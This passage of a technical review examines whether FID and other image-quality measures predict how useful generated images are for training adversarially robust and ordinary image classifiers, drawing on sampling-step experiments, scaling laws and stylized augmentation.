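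In both 2021 comparisons, StyleGAN had a better FID than DDPM, although DDPM's images were more useful. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) suggests that this is part of a wider pattern. People judged images from diffusion models to be more realistic than images from GANs, and the variety of the diffusion images was closer to that of the training data. Yet measures based on Inception consistently ranked the diffusion models lower. The paper recommends replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that learns general visual features without labels.

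Better features might correct the ranking of StyleGAN and DDPM, but other problems would remain. The same paper found memorised training images in the output of several generators, especially on CIFAR-10, and existing measures of memorisation failed to detect them. A score that agrees better with human judgement may also fail to predict which generator helps adversarial training, because the flaws people notice may not be the ones that affect robust classifiers.

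For adversarial training, an adversarially trained feature network seems a more natural choice. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) proposes R-FID, which replaces Inception with a version trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations, so that FID is harder to manipulate with small pixel changes. Such a network should be less sensitive to differences that a small perturbation can erase, which is the idea behind ARC. R-FID would also require no new training for each generator.

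Precision and recall would separate two faults that FID combines. Precision is the share of generated images that lie near real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie near generated ones. Neither 2021 comparison reports them. Gowal and colleagues published their generated images, so it would be fairly easy to test how well precision, recall, R-FID and FID with DINOv2 features predict the known robust accuracies.

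### A measure that takes labels into account

In November 2026, Kua and Song related the benefit of generated images to another measure of distance, but only for ordinary training. They trained four types of classifier on six datasets with images from a VAE, the diffusion models DDPM and VP-SDE, and a flow-matching model. Their measure is a lower bound on the total variation distance between real and generated data. For a set of trained classifiers $f$, they estimate it as

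$$\hat{L}=\max_f\big|\text{error of }f\text{ on real test images}-\text{error of }f\text{ on generated images}\big|.$$

A classifier's error rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, so a large change shows that they differ substantially. Mislabeled images also change the error rate, so the measure can detect label mistakes that FID and ARC miss. Kua and Song used 36 classifiers and about 5,000 new images for each generator.

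They report both $\hat{L}$ and FID, but plot accuracy gains only against $\hat{L}$. The two measures disagree most clearly on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The VAE has the worst FID there, at 20.9, compared with 3.0 to 8.0 for the other generators. But it ties with flow matching for the lowest $\hat{L}$, at 0.03, compared with 0.13 for DDPM. When half the training images were generated, all four classifiers did better with the VAE's images than with DDPM's. The differences were only 0.05 to 0.39 points, partly because every classifier was already about 99% accurate.

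On CIFAR-10, both measures correctly identify the VAE as the worst generator, with an FID of 113.9 and an $\hat{L}$ of 0.77. They are less helpful for the other three.

| Generator | FID | $\hat{L}$ | ViT | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-V2 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | | | 85.44% | 87.67% | 82.52% | 94.85% |
| DDPM | 11.0 | 0.10 | 93.31% | 93.41% | 91.94% | 94.74% |
| Flow matching | 9.3 | 0.06 | 92.60% | 93.08% | 91.69% | 94.17% |
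| VP-SDE | 6.7 | 0.03 | 92.73% | 93.12% | 91.94% | 94.43% |

The last four columns give clean accuracy with eight generated images for every real one. DDPM has the worst FID and the largest $\hat{L}$ of the three, but its images gave the highest accuracy with three classifiers and tied for the highest with the fourth. The differences are at most 0.71 points, and Kua and Song trained each generator only once, so another training run might have changed the order.

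Their measure also helps little in choosing a generator in advance, because it requires trained classifiers, and 32 of the 36 had already trained on images from the generator in question. Kua and Song warn that some of the same test errors enter both $\hat{L}$ and the accuracy gains, which could make the two look more closely related than they are.

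## Changing image quality on purpose: sampling steps, scaling laws and stylized images

FID ranks sets of images from one diffusion model almost perfectly, although it misranks generators of different types. When Wang and colleagues changed only the number of denoising steps in EDM, robust accuracy rose as FID fell and dropped slightly when FID got worse again. Bartoldson and colleagues later built FID into a formula for a classifier's loss under attack. These results are consistent with FID's misranking of different generators if FID mostly measures sampling errors within one model and misses other differences between models. The evidence that it misses those other differences is less complete.

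### Sampling steps

With few denoising steps, each step removes more noise, and the errors add up. More steps reduce the errors but take longer.

The table shows how the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 changed as Wang and colleagues used more steps to generate its million class-conditional images.

| Change in steps | FID | Robust accuracy | Change in points | Gain per point of FID | Gain per halving of FID |
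|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 35.54 to 2.477 | 57.78% to 62.81% | +5.03 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| 10 to 20 | 2.477 to 1.824 | 62.81% to 63.35% | +0.54 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 20 to 40 | 1.824 to 1.883 | 63.35% to 63.03% | −0.32 | | |

Extra sampling steps soon stop helping, mainly because they stop improving FID. The gain per point of FID was larger among the good images, but the gain per halving of FID was nearly constant. With unconditional images, the gain was also about 1.2 points per halving in both stretches. A drop in FID from 4 to 2 may therefore help about as much as a drop from 20 to 10. This rule is rough because no setting had an FID between 2.7 and 35.

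The changes beyond 20 steps are close to the limit of what the experiment can detect. If the 0.12-point variation between repeated runs is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, so a fall of 0.32 points suggests a real effect but could be due to chance.

The order of the results is better evidence. With each increase in sampling steps from 20 to 40, FID rose and robust accuracy fell: 63.35%, 63.31%, 63.25%, 63.13% and 63.03%. The pattern was nearly the same for the unconditional images. The order is more consistent than one would expect from runs that vary by 0.12 points, so the runs may have shared some randomness, such as the initial weights.

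These figures all come from AutoAttack because some PGD results look unreliable. At five steps, for example, the classifier did worse under PGD than under AutoAttack, which should be the harder test.

A million images made in five steps, with an FID of 35.54, added 3.41 points to the 54.37% that the same network reached with real images only. But 100,000 images made in 20 steps helped more, giving 58.85%. Ten steps may be a reasonable compromise when computing time is short. Generating five million images took 5.37 hours with ten steps, compared with 10.92 hours with 20, and the loss of 0.54 points was about the same as from cutting the number of 20-step images from a million to 500,000.

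The published FIDs probably do not describe the exact images used for training. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, measured an FID of 2.52 for the million CIFAR-10 images that Wang and colleagues released, compared with the published 1.82. They attribute the difference to the confidence filter. If they are right, the filter changed FID about as much as going from 10 to 20 steps did. It may have affected the five-step images differently, since they contained many more bad images to remove.

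### Solvers and model variants

Researchers can also reduce sampling errors by changing the solver, the rule that computes each step. Euler's method moves in a straight line in the direction the network gives at the start of the step. Heun's method checks the direction again at the end and uses the average of the two directions, which takes about twice as long per step. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on an unconditional diffusion model from 2021, giving Euler's method twice as many steps to keep the generation time about equal.

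| Sampler | Hours for 5 million images | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's method | 3.75 | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% |
| Heun's method with EDM's choice of time steps | 3.62 | 4.03 | 87.82% | 61.29% |
| The same, with EDM's noise and scaling schedule | 3.62 | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |

Robust accuracy again rose as FID fell. The first improvement, 0.76 points, is clearly larger than chance would explain, but the second, 0.17 points, is not. The gains were 0.6 and 0.4 points per halving of FID, at most half of those expected from the step experiment.

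The older model's images were also less useful than EDM's at a similar FID. With the best sampler, they had an FID of 2.98 and gave the classifier a clean accuracy of 88.09%, while unconditional EDM images made in 10 steps had an FID of 2.637 and gave 89.40%. That gap of 1.31 points is large for such a small difference in FID, since clean accuracy rose by only 0.27 points when the older model's FID improved from 4.03 to 2.98. FID therefore doesn't always reflect how useful images are for training, even when both sets come from diffusion models.

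The two variants of EDM, which use different network designs but the same training method, had nearly equal FIDs (1.824 and 1.832), and adversarial training with their images gave nearly equal robust accuracies (63.35% and 63.29%).

### A scaling law that includes image quality

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues added image quality as a third quantity. They used images from seven sources, with FIDs ranging from 35.54 to 1.65. Five were the diffusion model EDM run with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 sampling steps. The others were PFGM++, which is closely related to diffusion models but takes its equations from electrostatics, and DG, a diffusion model that uses a discriminator to correct its steps.

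They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated images. They used no real images in training and showed each network almost every image only once, so the results reflect the value of new images, not repeated ones. They measured the TRADES loss on real test photographs under a 40-step PGD attack.

For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, their main formula is

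$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\eta}.$$

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to the limited number of images. The third remains however large the network and dataset become. The fitted values are $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$, $\beta=0.23$, $\zeta=-0.28$ and $\eta=0.16$.

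Worse images raise the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, because $\eta$ is positive, and shrink the part that more images can remove, because $\zeta$ is negative. For example, going from 10 million to 100 million images lowers the predicted loss by 0.076 at an FID of 1.65 but by only 0.047 at an FID of 14.26. By the paper's conversion from loss to accuracy, those reductions correspond to gains of about 5.7 and 3.5 percentage points.

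The formula should not be used for datasets smaller than the five million images of the smallest runs. With one million images, each seen once, it predicts a lower loss for EDM's 20-step images than for perfect ones, which makes no sense.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to 40 runs with DG images, then fitted the two FID exponents to runs with EDM images made in 7, 10 and 20 steps. They held back PFGM++ and six-step EDM as a test. The predicted losses closely matched the measured ones for both, although the paper shows this only in plots, without error figures. PFGM++ was an easy test because its FID of 1.76 lies between those of two sources used in the fit. Six-step EDM was a harder test because its FID of 14.26 is about twice the highest value in the fit. The formula no longer worked well when the fit included the five-step images, which had an FID of 35.54.

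A second formula fits all seven sources:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\Big(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\Big)^{\beta}+E+\eta\log(1+\text{FID}).$$

Inside the large brackets, $B/D$ shrinks as the number of images grows, but the FID term stays the same. Once $B/D$ is the smaller of the two, adding images has little effect. The next table uses the fitted values ($B=7000$, $Q=0.007$, $\kappa=0.6$, $\beta=0.22$) to show where this happens for each source. It also gives the accuracy that the first formula predicts for a network and dataset of unlimited size.

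| Source | FID | Number of images at which the two terms are equal | Predicted accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | 300,000 | formula does not fit |
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 4 million | 70% |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 30 million | 76% |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 400 million | 82% |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | 1 billion | 83% |
| PFGM++ | 1.76 | 1.1 billion | 83% |
| DG | 1.65 | 1.3 billion | 84% |

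The image counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because small changes in the rounded constants shift them a lot. The accuracies are for PGD, which gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack. Still, the table shows why the choice between 10 and 20 steps could matter more with hundreds of millions of images, though it made little difference with a million.

### Larger networks or more images

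Better images also change how best to spend a fixed amount of compute. For each source, Bartoldson and colleagues found the network size and number of images that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget $C$, then fitted

$$N^*\propto C^{a},\qquad D^*\propto C^{b}.$$

The five-step EDM images gave $a=0.73$ and $b=0.27$, and PFGM++ gave $a=0.56$ and $b=0.43$. With ten times the compute, the best plan for the five-step images is therefore a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. For PFGM++ the factors are 3.6 and 2.7. When the images are poor, most of any extra compute is best put into a larger network, because more of the same images would add little.

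Part of this contrast may come from the design of the experiment. The five-step sets stopped at 30 million images, while the PFGM++ sets went up to 100 million, so at large budgets only the network could keep growing on the five-step images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the exponents also moved closer together between five-step and six-step EDM, which had the same limit. The main formula supports this too, since for equal compute the best network it gives for images with an FID of 14.26 is nearly three times as large as the one for images with an FID of 1.65.

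The laws also led to better classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the previous best classifier, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, was too large for its compute budget. They used the same compute to train a smaller network, a WRN-82-8 with less than a third as many parameters, on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the WRN-70-16. Another of their networks, trained without any real images, reached 71.7%.

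### The predicted ceiling near 90%

If FID is zero and the network and dataset grow without limit, the main formula gives a loss of 0.48, or an accuracy of about 90%. The second formula gives 0.52, or about 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with perfect images. Their best classifier took a little over $10^{21}$.

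They suggest that the ceiling comes from the attacks. Within the usual limit of 8/255, AutoAttack sometimes changes an image so much that people no longer recognise its original class. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best classifier. The team judged 727 of these invalid because they showed no clear object or seemed to show one from another class. Assuming that people would recognise every image the classifier got right, the three labellers' average accuracy would be 90.46%.

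The close agreement between 90% and 90.46% may be partly luck. The lowest FID in the data was 1.65, where the predicted limit is 84%, so the rise from 84% to about 90% depends entirely on the formula's shape near zero. An FID of zero also doesn't guarantee perfect data, since the images could still have wrong labels.

### Stylized images

Siedel and colleagues made generated images much worse, as measured by FID, and found that they became more useful. But they studied robustness to corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, not to adversarial attacks. Unlike a corruption, which doesn't depend on the classifier, an adversarial attack is chosen to fool a particular one.

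They took the images released by Wang and colleagues and gave some of them the style of randomly chosen paintings. The method passes an image through a network, replaces the mean and standard deviation of its features with those of a painting, and uses a second network to turn the features back into an image. The objects mostly keep their shapes but get new colours and textures. FID compares the means and covariances of similar features, so stylizing the images almost has to make it worse.

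On CIFAR-100, the FID of the generated images was 3.32 without stylization and 41.12 when all of them were stylized. When generated images made up 70% of the training mix, clean accuracy was highest with 40% of them stylized (FID 9.55), and accuracy on corrupted images was highest with 50% stylized (FID 13.06). On TinyImageNet, classifiers trained only on generated images were most robust to corruptions when every image was stylized, which gave an FID of 39.12, compared with 17.67 for the original images.

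In one CIFAR-100 test, adding stylization to training with generated images raised accuracy on corrupted images from 51.96% to 63.69% and clean accuracy from 80.26% to 81.25%. Siedel and colleagues think that generated images have good shapes but flawed textures, and that the random textures it adds stop the classifier from learning the flaws.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found a similar weakness in images from text-to-image models. They trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on real ones. These classifiers performed worse than ones trained on real images, but the gap was much smaller for a classifier that saw only depth maps, which remove colour and texture, than for one that saw only 9-by-9-pixel patches.

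It is unclear whether stylization would help against adversarial attacks. Wang and colleagues tried five other ways of altering the training images, including CutMix, in adversarial training with a million EDM images. None improved on ordinary cropping and flipping, and CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%. The stylization result does show that a deliberate change that helps the classifier can worsen FID, just as sampling errors can.

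### Why FID works within one model but not across generators

Changing the number of sampling steps changes how accurately the sampler follows its path. What the network has learned about each class stays the same, so differences in FID mostly reflect sampling errors. Two separately designed generators can also differ in the variety of their images, how often their labels are wrong and the fine patterns they leave in images, all of which FID can miss.

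Combining the experiments of Wang and colleagues with those of Gowal and colleagues gives a rough test of this explanation. The next table lists results for a WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from unconditional diffusion models, GANs or a VAE. Both studies labeled the images with an ordinary classifier that was about 96% accurate, and their networks had almost the same robust accuracy when trained without generated images (54.37% and 54.44%).

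| Generated images | FID | Robust accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% | Gowal and colleagues |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.64 | 61.92% | Wang and colleagues |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% | Gowal and colleagues |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | Gowal and colleagues |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% | Gowal and colleagues |
| EDM, 5 steps | 37.78 | 57.19% | Wang and colleagues |

StyleGAN2 and ten-step EDM have nearly the same FID, but EDM's images gave 3.75 points more robust accuracy. In the step experiment, a gap that large would correspond to an eightfold difference in FID. Five-step EDM has by far the worst FID in the table, yet its images helped more than BigGAN's or VDVAE's. The training recipes differed somewhat, and the filter may have improved the five-step images well beyond their listed FID. These two factors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since DDPM also beat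 StyleGAN2 within a single study.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* found that FID barely changes when labels are wrong. Wrong labels probably do not explain the differences in the table, though, because classifiers of similar accuracy supplied all the labels.

Differences in variety could plausibly explain the rest, but experiments with a single model cannot confirm this because variety and realism change together. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, drew eight sets of 50,000 images from one DDPM, varying the number of steps and whether the sampler added fresh noise at each step. Coverage of the CIFAR-10 test set fell every time FID rose.

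| Sampler | FID | Coverage of test set | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fresh noise, 100 steps | 9.46 | 25.33% | 30.91% |
| No fresh noise, 25 steps | 16.99 | 22.82% | 26.70% |
| Fresh noise, 250 steps | 29.96 | 20.14% | 29.30% |
| Fresh noise, 175 steps | 36.52 | 18.96% | 31.80% |
| Fresh noise, 150 steps | 44.70 | 17.73% | 9.49% |
| Fresh noise, 120 steps | 61.41 | 15.15% | 8.10% |
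| Fresh noise, 110 steps | 69.47 | 13.75% | 7.37% |
| Fresh noise, 100 steps | 76.47 | 12.56% | 7.40% |

Liu and colleagues report a linear relation between accuracy and each quality measure, with an $R^2$ of 70% to 76%, but the numbers look more like a step. Accuracy lies between 26.70% and 31.80% for the four best image sets, with the highest value at an FID of 36.52, and then drops below the 10% expected from guessing. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, they used the generated images, without labels, to train a network that cleans up each input before it reaches a fixed classifier. They then trained the classifier's last layer on real photographs. The results show that very bad images can ruin this method, but they don't show that small improvements in FID help it.

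Results from ordinary training suggest that missing variety can outweigh better-looking images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, using 100,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes from each. When the prompt was just the class name, newer models tended to follow it better, but classifiers trained on their images tended to be less accurate on real photographs. Many of the newer models' images clustered in a narrow part of the real distribution, leaving much of it uncovered. Prompting with detailed captions of real photographs made the images more useful for training, but still less useful than real ones.

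That comparison did not use FID or adversarial training. A closer test would be to train the same classifier on StyleGAN2 images and on ten-step EDM images, with the same labeller and no filter. The two image sets have matching FIDs, so any difference in robust accuracy would have to come from something FID doesn't measure. Removing some kinds of image from the EDM set, while keeping its FID about the same, would then show how much of that difference is due to variety.
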